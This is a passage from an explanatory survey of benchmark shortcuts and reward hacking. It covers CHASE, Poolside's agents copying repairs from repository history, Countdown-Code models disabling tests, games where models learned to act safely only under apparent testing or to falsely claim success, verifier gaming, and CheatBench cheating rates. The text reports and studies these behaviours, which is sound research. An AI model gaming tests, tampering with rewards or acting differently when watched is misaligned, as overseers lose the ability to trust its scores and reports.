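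Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If years of selection had fitted the models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came out of the most tuning. Instead, better models tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10 the results fit the formula

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images goes with an improvement from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. On ImageNet each point gained on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new ones, and on both collections the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their new photographs. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*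 (2018), also found that tuning on the test results had not led to overfitting.

These studies are good evidence that selection did not depend much on the peculiarities of individual images. They could not detect reliance on a pattern shared by the whole collection, like the positions of the stars and moons in the earlier example, because new images chosen in the same way from the same source would have it too. If the better classifiers were only better at using such a pattern, their ranking would stay the same on the new images. Removing questions that a model can answer from these patterns would reduce the problem.

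An agent also has more ways to take a shortcut than an image classifier does. Its harness can even contain a developer's instructions for taking one.

### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

Some developers now have a coding agent improve the harness around a fixed model. The agent reads the scores and the records of past attempts, edits the prompts, memory or search rules, and tests the result. To guard against shortcuts, developers usually forbid edits that mention particular tasks and check the harness on tasks withheld from the agent.

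Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, explain why testing on held-out tasks does not catch every shortcut. A task-specific shortcut works on only one or a few tasks. A harness might, for example, recognise a question's identifier and open the document known to contain its answer, which raises the score on development tasks but fails on held-out ones. A benchmark-wide shortcut uses a pattern in how the benchmark presents all its tasks, such as file names, folder layout or the order of search results. If the relevant documents usually have short file names, a harness that opens those first will also do better on held-out tasks.

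One of their examples is OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury documents. More than half of the questions mention a scale such as millions, and 95.2% of the unit statements the researchers identified in the documents come immediately before a table. A harness could learn to look for units only there. Telling the model to keep track of units is legitimate because the task requires it, but relying on their usual position works only while the benchmark's documents keep the same layout.

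### How CHASE tests an improvement

CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the presentation of the tasks and measures how much of a harness's improvement survives. The gain of a harness is its score minus the score of the initial harness on the same version of the benchmark. Then

gain loss = gain on the released version − gain on the changed version

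Suppose an improved harness raises the score from 60 to 70 on the released version, and from 50 to 52 on the changed version. The gain falls from 10 points to 2, so the gain loss is 8. This excludes the initial harness's own 10-point drop, which may only mean that the new presentation is harder for any harness. A negative gain loss means that the improvement is larger on the changed version.

Two coding agents, a Proposer and a Challenger, take turns. In each round, the Proposer edits the harness to raise the score. CHASE keeps the highest-scoring candidate that loses at most 5 points of its gain under every presentation change in an archive, which at first contains only the released version. If no candidate qualifies, CHASE goes back to the initial harness. The Challenger then looks for a new presentation change that removes as much of the chosen harness's gain as possible.

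On OfficeQA, the Challenger suggests eight changes per round, and CHASE tries up to two of them on a separate set of tasks. CHASE then tests the change with the larger gain loss on a third set of tasks to confirm it. If the loss there is at least 7.5 points, CHASE adds the change to the archive, and it restricts later rounds. The new tasks are needed because picking the change with the larger loss tends to exaggerate that loss, just as picking the best checkpoint exaggerates its score. In a run on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, one change had a gain loss of 4.44 points when the Challenger found it and −1.56 points on the confirmation tasks.

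A program has to verify each change before any model runs on it. The program applies seven checks:

- The question and the correct answer stay the same.
- The documents contain the same information.
- The agent has the same tools and limits.
- The scorer gives the same verdicts on fixed examples.
- Only the declared features change.
- The change follows one rule for all tasks and doesn't use their answers.
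- Running the change again gives the same result, and reversible changes restore the original.

These checks depend on what the designer considers part of the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that CHASE could remove a project's later history from SWE-bench Verified to expose harnesses that read it. But the document check used for OfficeQA would reject this change because it removes information. The designer first has to decide that the later history isn't part of the task, and then write a check that allows its removal.

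CHASE also can't expose a harness that exploits weak tests, because the scorer has to stay the same. A wrong patch that passes incomplete tests will still pass after the Challenger rearranges the issue text, so the harness will keep its gain.

Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much of a gain could come from benchmark-wide shortcuts, but it is less informative than the experiments. The limit applies only if some combination of the archived changes removes all of these shortcuts, which nobody can verify when the shortcuts are unknown. It is also very loose for small samples. With two versions in the archive and 95% confidence, the formula adds a margin of about 68 points for 76 test tasks and 129 points for 21.

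### What CHASE found

The clearest results come from Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues planted the shortcuts. Each of its 320 tasks requires a calculation from two of twelve documents. In the released version, the two relevant documents usually have features that make them easier to find, such as short file names, shallow folders and early places in the search results. The researchers also made a version in which none of these features indicates which documents are relevant. The table gives the scores on 208 tasks kept aside until the end. HarnessEvolve, another method for improving harnesses, uses held-out tasks to choose among them.

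| Harness | Released version | Known shortcuts removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 81.89% | 15.22% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% |
| Selected on the version without shortcuts | 83.01% | 32.69% |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% |

A developer who compared harnesses only on the released version's tasks held out from development would choose the wrong one. HarnessEvolve scores highest on those tasks, 11.70 points above the initial harness, but without the shortcuts it gains only 3.04 points, and the confidence interval includes zero. CHASE gains 5.29 points on the released version and 23.08 without the shortcuts.

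The low scores in the last column don't mean that the rest of each score came from shortcuts. The agent could open files only six times per task and saw three records each time, so it could not read everything. Removing the helpful features also made the relevant documents harder to reach. The comparison between harnesses is still fair, because they all faced the same limits. It is less clear why CHASE beat the harness that the researchers selected on the shortcut-free version, although the method behind that harness, unlike CHASE, had rules against narrow edits.

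On OfficeQA, the Challenger suspected that the first improved harness relied on the usual position of units and notes. CHASE responded by putting the text of each search result into a new field labelled as table context. The harness's gain fell from +8.16 points to −5.10 on the development tasks, and a 14-point drop in gain on fresh questions confirmed the effect. But this change had not moved any text, and when the researchers also moved the notes, the harness's score stayed the same. The harness was sensitive to the format of the search results, but there is little sign that it used the suspected shortcut.

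CHASE's limit on how much a gain may shrink on the changed version can also rule out a better harness. In the second OfficeQA round, one candidate gained 15.31 points on the released version and 9.18 on the changed version. CHASE rejected it because the gain shrank by 6.12 points, more than the 5 allowed. In the next round, CHASE chose a harness that gained 4.08 points on the released version and nothing on the changed one. These gains come from only 49 questions with two attempts each, but a developer who wanted the best performance on both versions would have preferred the rejected candidate. On the 76 final questions, CHASE scored 68.86% on the released version and HarnessEvolve scored 69.30%, not a clear difference.

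The last experiment used difficult programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, a benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench. The Challenger put tags around the issue text and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. The final comparison covered only 21 tasks, with five attempts at each. The pass counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Harness | Passes out of 105, released version | Passes out of 105, changed version | Gain, released version | Gain, changed version |
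| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 59 | 60 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 8.57 points | 3.81 points |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 11.43 points | 10.48 points |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its gain over the initial harness, while CHASE kept nearly all of its gain. But HarnessEvolve's loss amounts to five attempts, because it passed four fewer after the change and the initial harness passed one more. The confidence intervals for the score differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero. The evidence is stronger for CHASE's lead over the initial harness on the released version, which has an interval from 1.90 to 22.86 points.

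The results during development varied even more. For an earlier CHASE harness, the same change increased the gain by 16 points on the ten tasks where the Challenger first tried it, but reduced it by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks. With so few tasks, it is hard to tell whether a harness depends on the format or the results differ by chance.

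## What has been recorded in training pipelines and evaluations

Most of the experiments described so far use small models or shortcuts that researchers planted. Developers have also found shortcuts in their own training runs, sometimes because a score rose faster than expected. Other groups have measured how often finished models take shortcuts on unfamiliar tasks, with results ranging from 0% to 78%. Much of that spread comes from how each group set up the opportunity to take a shortcut and what it counted as one.

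### A weekend jump at Poolside

In May 2026, Poolside described a reinforcement learning run in which its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose over a weekend by 20% (presumably percentage points) to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The evaluation team suspected a shortcut because no other benchmark showed the same jump.

Like SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro uses real repairs from public projects. Its test environments still contained each project's later history, and the agent was looking up the repairs there, as IQuest-Coder-V1 had done.

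An auditor can find this flaw without a model by checking whether an environment contains anything newer than the task. Someone had reported it for SWE-Bench Pro the year before. Poolside found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds SWE-PolyBench's environments, and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes it in SWE-bench Verified, where agents could look up newer versions of the code they were repairing.

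Poolside's account is a developer's own report, and it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The company published excerpts that show an agent copying from the history, but not the score after the repair, the number of passes that depended on copying, or the exploit rates from before the jump. A sudden rise during training fits the steep curves in the planted experiments, but the excerpts don't prove that this run taught the model to search the history. Poolside also saw similar behaviour in other developers' agents, which its own training can't explain.

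Deleting the later history was easy. Blocking GitHub was harder because the software that sets up and scores the tasks also needed access to it, but the block worked for this family of benchmarks. Agents then tried web archives and package registries, not always successfully. In a graphics task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent found a related program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Poolside declined to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is part of programming. An audit can find such accessible material in advance, but whether using it is a shortcut depends on the skill the task is meant to test.

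Other developers' shortcuts would not have shown up in a check of the files, because they came from what the training reward favoured. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report of a training run that the company rolled back. The agents in that run had learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned, and to add excessive disclaimers, which raised a reward for honesty. A designer could have looked for the disclaimer shortcut by adding disclaimers to finished answers and scoring them again.

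### Cheating examples in the training data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger model. If some of those solutions use a shortcut, the model can already use it when reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a few such examples make.

Researchers measured hacking in the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model is rewarded for passing the test, but the researchers separately check its answer against the original numbers and target. They count a response as a hack if it passes the test but fails this check, so the hacking rate doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

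Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and fine-tuned them on solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. Following common practice, they kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. But o4-mini had occasionally tampered with the test when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

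The fine-tuned models hardly ever hacked at first, but several started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate was 96.3% when it always gave its most likely response and 85% when its responses varied. But Llama3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero, and the rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The fine-tuned models in these runs had also seen thousands of honest solutions, so the runs differ from the first set in two ways. A second experiment kept the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and changed only the share of cheating solutions.

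| Model | Hacking rate with 5% cheating examples | Hacking rate with 10% or 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

The set of 2,000 contained 100 cheating examples (5%), and the larger set contained 190. Llama-3.2-3B still hacked far more after fine-tuning on the smaller set, so the share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. The larger set also meant longer fine-tuning on honest solutions, which could account for part of the difference.

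Cheating examples aren't necessary, though. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached about 60% through reinforcement learning alone, more than Qwen2.5-3B reached with any of these mixtures. The Instruct model changed the target to a number it could reach, while the fine-tuned 7B model almost always disabled the test, one of the tricks in o4-mini's solutions.

Khalifa and colleagues report that the hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They used another language model to identify cheating there, so this evidence is less exact than the Countdown results.

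The researchers could have found the shortcut before training, because the model had permission to edit its own test. They could also have removed every cheating example by checking each answer against the original problem, although few real tasks allow a check this easy and exact.

### Four planted design errors

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines other kinds of flaw. Each of its four "vulnerability games" contains one design error, and the prompts never tell the model to exploit it. The table's descriptions draw on IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*.

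| Game | Design error | What models learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-conditional compliance | The style of a prompt reveals whether it is a test | To behave safely only when a prompt looks like a test |
| Audited self-grading | Models report whether their own answers are right, and audits are rare | To claim success regardless |
| Proxy metric gaming | The reward for a summary counts overlapping words | To copy text |
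| Reward tampering | The model's output includes an editable score field | To change the score |

According to IBM Research, models found the exploit by chance in the first two games, and training amplified it. In the summary game, copying earned more from the start. The ordinary measure of performance sometimes stayed level or improved while the exploit spread, so a developer who watched only that measure would have seen nothing wrong.

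The paper's abstract describes the transfer of exploits to new tasks as "structured but limited", while IBM Research, whose staff led the work, says the exploits behave like general skills. It is safer to rely on the abstract, because IBM's account is a summary for a general audience. Both sources report that models can learn exploits when fine-tuned on the output of a model that already uses them.

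Someone reading the reward rules carefully could have found all four errors without training a model. But the researchers put those errors in the games, so the games aren't evidence of how common such errors are in real benchmarks.

### A verifier that accepts a list

A verifier can also accept the wrong kind of answer even when the model can't edit any files. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports an example in SLR-Bench, a test of logical reasoning. Each task describes trains and their cars and identifies the eastbound ones. The model is prompted to write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier only checks whether the rule labels every train in the task correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

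To detect this, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name, leave colours and other properties unchanged, and check the same answer again. They call the method Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, because the renamed task has the same logical structure as the original. The red-car rule passes both checks. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one, such as a list of the old names, counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

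The renaming doesn't catch every shortcut. A rule could describe each eastbound train by its own unique combination of cars, and it would still work after the renaming even though it only lists the trains one by one.

The next table covers the 250 hardest tasks. The last two columns come from adding up the published counts and percentages.

| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming | Passed by a shortcut | Score from the simple verifier |
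| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | about 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | about 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The simple verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although about 96% of its passes came from shortcuts. Few shortcuts appeared on easy tasks, and shortcuts became more common when a model had more time to reason. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and just over 80 at high effort.

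Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning against a verifier. Their comparison between models supports this only weakly, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its closed models, and two OLMo-3 models that had this kind of training used no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, used 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

The training experiment is much stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, trained identically except that one was rewarded by the simple verifier and the other on the renamed tasks. In the simple-verifier run, the model's scores on the simple verifier and the renamed tasks moved together until about step 250. The simple-verifier score then kept rising while the renamed-task score levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the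 run rewarded on the renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero. Since only the reward differed, the simple verifier must have caused the gap, although this is one pair of runs on one type of problem.

A designer could have found the flaw by giving the verifier a list of the correct labels, which the task itself provides.

### Shortcuts on unfamiliar benchmarks

In all these cases, a model had trained on the flawed task or a similar one. Finished models also use shortcuts on benchmarks that are new to them. Shetty and Jain (2025) work on GSO, a benchmark in which models must make real software run faster without breaking it. They found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests had missed. GSO's designers had left these openings by accident, since the benchmark was not an experiment on cheating.

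*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) directly measures whether agents exploit shortcuts. It covers four kinds of work, such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, in tasks of six steps each. Thaman left openings that he considers normal in public benchmarks, such as grading scripts and background files in the agent's workspace. A hidden check outside the workspace tests whether the work is correct, and separate rules flag exploits in the record of the agent's actions, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false flags and no missed exploits.

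Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 had a rate of 11.8%. Thaman also compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but learned mainly from examples afterwards, and found a rate of 0.6% for V3. He calls this strong evidence that exploiting is associated with reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining.

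The overall gap is far too large to be chance, but the breakdown by type of work is harder to interpret. Thaman gives V3 rates as low as 0.4% for one type. Ten tasks of six steps make only 60 observations, and one exploit in 60 would be 1.7%, so these figures can't be simple proportions of the sample he describes.

When Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the available shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from zero to 1.8% for one Claude model, and from zero to 1.2% for the other. The two Claude increases could be chance, but a rise across all the models would be expected if shortcuts become more attractive as honest success becomes rarer.

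Most of the exploits were also preventable. Thaman restricted which files agents could read, protected the grading code and checked each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of correct work fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Listing what the agent could read and change would have revealed many of these weaknesses before the first run.

### CheatBench and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

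CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced much higher rates. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that his team first noticed the problem in a benchmark of freelance work, where an agent might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator. Phan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that reward gaming contributed to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

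CheatBench has ten categories, from mathematical research to board games. Most contain a planted clue that leads to material the agent shouldn't use. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, and the image file points to another file with the coordinates. Trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but noticing the clue doesn't. The prompts make clear that the user expects independent work, usually without listing forbidden actions.

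The overall figure, an average of the ten categories, ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5's average combines 0% in five categories with 62% in mathematics, where the temptation was a planted archive with a claimed proof. One category, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's views, rather than how often it cheats.

Phan and colleagues stress that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted, not that it is honest. A designer also can't use the scores to determine whether another benchmark has a shortcut, but they give some idea of how likely current agents are to use one that is easy to find.

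Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December, with reward hacking as one of its 17 benchmarks. The company's announcement gives reward hacking rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for the five best models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti.bg reports a wider range over 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the same figures and adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

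With one attempt at each of 25 scenarios, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from repeated attempts or some form of averaging. A different set of 25 scenarios could change the ranking. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also evaluates models privately for AI labs and has published a policy on conflicts of interest.

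### Why the rates differ so widely

The same model can have very different rates on two of these benchmarks.

| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

In both sources, Opus 5.5 takes far fewer shortcuts than the other two models. The order of those two differs between the sources, and every rate is higher on CheatBench. The OpenAI models are harder to match across sources. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 47% on CheatBench, and Gray Swan's announcement lists "GPT6-Astra" among the models below 9.5%, but the press figures are for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be a later version.

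The rates differ partly because some shortcuts are harder to find than others. Thaman left files accessible, as many benchmarks do, while CheatBench plants clues and pairs them with difficult work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also plants shortcuts, in machine learning tasks with tables of data, and its judge found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents. GSO had a high rate, 30%, without planted clues, so the difficulty of finding a shortcut can't fully explain the differences.

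The benchmarks also count cheating in different units. Thaman mostly counts single steps, while CheatBench counts a whole attempt as cheating if it contains one cheating action. In software engineering, CheatBench counts a whole task as cheating if any of several attempts cheated. If o3 exploited each step independently at a rate of 11.8%, about 53% of six-step tasks would contain at least one exploit. The true share is probably smaller, because exploits tend to cluster. When Thaman joined tasks into chains of five, the models exploited 8.1% of the chains on average, less than half the rate that independent steps would produce.

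The age of the models matters too. Thaman's newest models are from 2025, while most of CheatBench's are from 2026. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and used fewer of those they found. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both benchmarks, which helps to partly separate the effect of model age from that of benchmark design. It exploited 4.6% of Thaman's tasks and averaged about 15% over eight CheatBench tasks. This threefold difference is much smaller than the gap between the two benchmarks' highest scores. But older models don't always cheat less, since GPT-5 tried to cheat on 95% of the photograph tasks.

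Small changes in a task's wording can also have a large effect on how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues tried another researcher's chess task, which asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When they instead asked agents to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Agents could reasonably have read the original request as allowing them to use a chess program, so some of the behavior recorded as cheating may not have been cheating.

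Direct instructions help less consistently. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the model's own work often reduced cheating on CheatBench, but asking for its own work increased cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that drew attention to valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Poolside's instruction not to copy existing solutions reduced copying but didn't end it.

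The harness can affect exploit rates as much as the model does. Phan and colleagues ran six models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a general one called Terminus-2. The average exploit rate over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 but hardly changed for Grok 4.6, from 86.4% to 86.9%. GPT-6 Astra's average also changed little, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. A developer who measures exploit rates in one harness and releases the model in another could therefore badly misjudge how often it will take a shortcut.

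## Testing whether questions can be answered without the intended skill

A designer can find one large class of shortcuts without measuring any system's exploit rate, which varies with the model, the harness and the wording of a task. In a partial-input probe, the designer withholds a part of every question that should be necessary and checks how well a model still scores. For example, if a benchmark really tests vision, a model that can't see the images should do no better than guessing.

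### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Partial-input probes became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed paid online workers a photograph's caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. It should be impossible to label a hypothesis such as "The boy is crying" without reading the caption.

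In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which uses more varied texts, the two scores were about 53% and 35%.

The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added words such as "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. The word "cat" was also a clue to contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentences longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave an example containing "animals",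 "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

The fault was in how often certain words appeared with certain labels across the whole dataset. Each label was correct for its own pair of sentences, so proofreading would not have exposed these patterns.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar probe, which read only the hypothesis, on ten datasets. On six of them, the probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, which researchers had generated automatically from another language task, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published model, which read both sentences.

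A high score alone doesn't indicate a shortcut. On a dataset about adding and removing adjectives, the probe scored 85.3%, but always guessing the most common label would have scored the same. Poliak and colleagues recommend reporting a hypothesis-only result with every new dataset of this kind, as a more demanding baseline than guessing the most common label.

The same procedure works for any task with separable parts. The designer removes a part from every training and test item, then trains and tests a new model on what is left. For SWE-bench, the designer could give the model only the issue, without the project's code. A model that still produced the right patch would have to be relying on memory or on a solution in the issue text.

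### Filtering out predictable items

A hypothesis-only probe finds patterns only in the part of the input that the designer thought to isolate. AFLite, a filtering method that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense problems, needs no such guess. It works in four steps:

1. Train a language model on a small sample of the data, use it to convert every other item into a list of numbers, and discard the sample.
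2. Split the remaining items at random many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other part.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable items, up to a fixed number, and go back to step 2 with the rest. Stop when the dataset reaches its target size or too few items score above a threshold.

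Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong language model at the time, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering had also shrunk the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, which could have caused part of the drop, so they trained RoBERTa on a random subset of the same size. It scored 88.3%. The smaller training set accounts for about 4 points of the 30-point drop, and the choice of items accounts for the other 26.

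Repeating the steps also mattered. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered the data only once, with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. Removing items changes how predictable the remaining ones are, so their predictability scores need recalculating.

But a predictable item doesn't necessarily contain a shortcut. AFLite's classifiers work from the full input, so they can also predict items that are easy even without a shortcut. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the filtered data, which suggests that AFLite had removed many of these easy items. There is some evidence that it also removed real shortcuts. Models trained on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI did better on HANS, a test designed to expose reliance on shared words and phrases. On one of its three kinds of item, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%.

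The filtered data still contained clues in the hypotheses. A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa scored 48.5%, down from 72.0% but well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing if the labels were still balanced. Filtering can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a designer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then indicate one of the other two labels.

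### The Test-set Stress-Test

Many current benchmarks consist only of a test set, which leaves a probe with nothing to train on. Brown and colleagues therefore train it on the test set itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test is meant for designers to run before release, and it uses cross-validation so that the probe never trains on a question it will be scored on:

1. Divide the test set into five equal parts, called folds.
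2. Train a text-only model on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold, without images or video.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model until each fold has been the fifth one once, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that the same model gets, also without images, before any training.

For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The text-only model is Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one data-centre GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

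The subtraction separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the other questions. A question that general knowledge can answer, like the earlier one about the refrigerator, adds about the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out. The frequent answer "2" in VSI-Bench's counting questions affects the difference because the model can learn it only from the answers in the training folds.

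The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows how GPT-4o did on multiple-choice questions without any images or training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
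| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |

The gains are large on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose designers generated questions from templates. MMStar serves as a control, because its designers had already excluded questions that language models could answer without the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so a simple test without images would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

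MMMU has the opposite problem. Its main weakness is that models can answer questions from pretrained knowledge, and training on its questions hardly helps. A designer who looked only at the gain from training would miss that weakness, so it makes sense to also test a strong model that hasn't been trained on the questions.

The gains are less precise than they look in the table. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit a random guess would earn. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but the extra points would only show that the model had learned the answer format. The gain on CV-Bench also varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 points when the score is the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 when it is the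 share of questions answered correctly. The probability-based gain on MMStar is also +5.4.

MMMU is also much smaller, so its probe trained on at most about 680 questions at a time, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. A pattern of the same strength would be harder to learn from so few examples, so a small gain on a small benchmark is weaker evidence that the questions are free of shortcuts.

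### Finding the pattern behind a high score

Because the language model's score doesn't show which pattern it learned, Brown and colleagues use a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. A person chooses its input features, such as the type of object in the question and the average answer for that type in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor and shows which features mattered most.

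On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline that relied on common answers. Nearly all of its success came from one feature, the average size of that type of object. Dishwashers in the benchmark averaged 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so the average was nearly always a good answer. Ceiling lights averaged 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so a model would need the video to estimate their size. A designer could drop the dishwashers or look for some with more unusual sizes.

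Features like these can accidentally contain the answer to the question being scored, which would make the probe's score meaningless. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling the correct answers in the held-out fold, which should not change any of that fold's features.

They also tested whether ordinary training would teach a model these patterns. They used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about rooms that were not in the benchmark, and fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9% to 44.7%. This suggests that much of the improvement came from learning the patterns rather than from better spatial understanding.

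### Removing questions and checking against random removal

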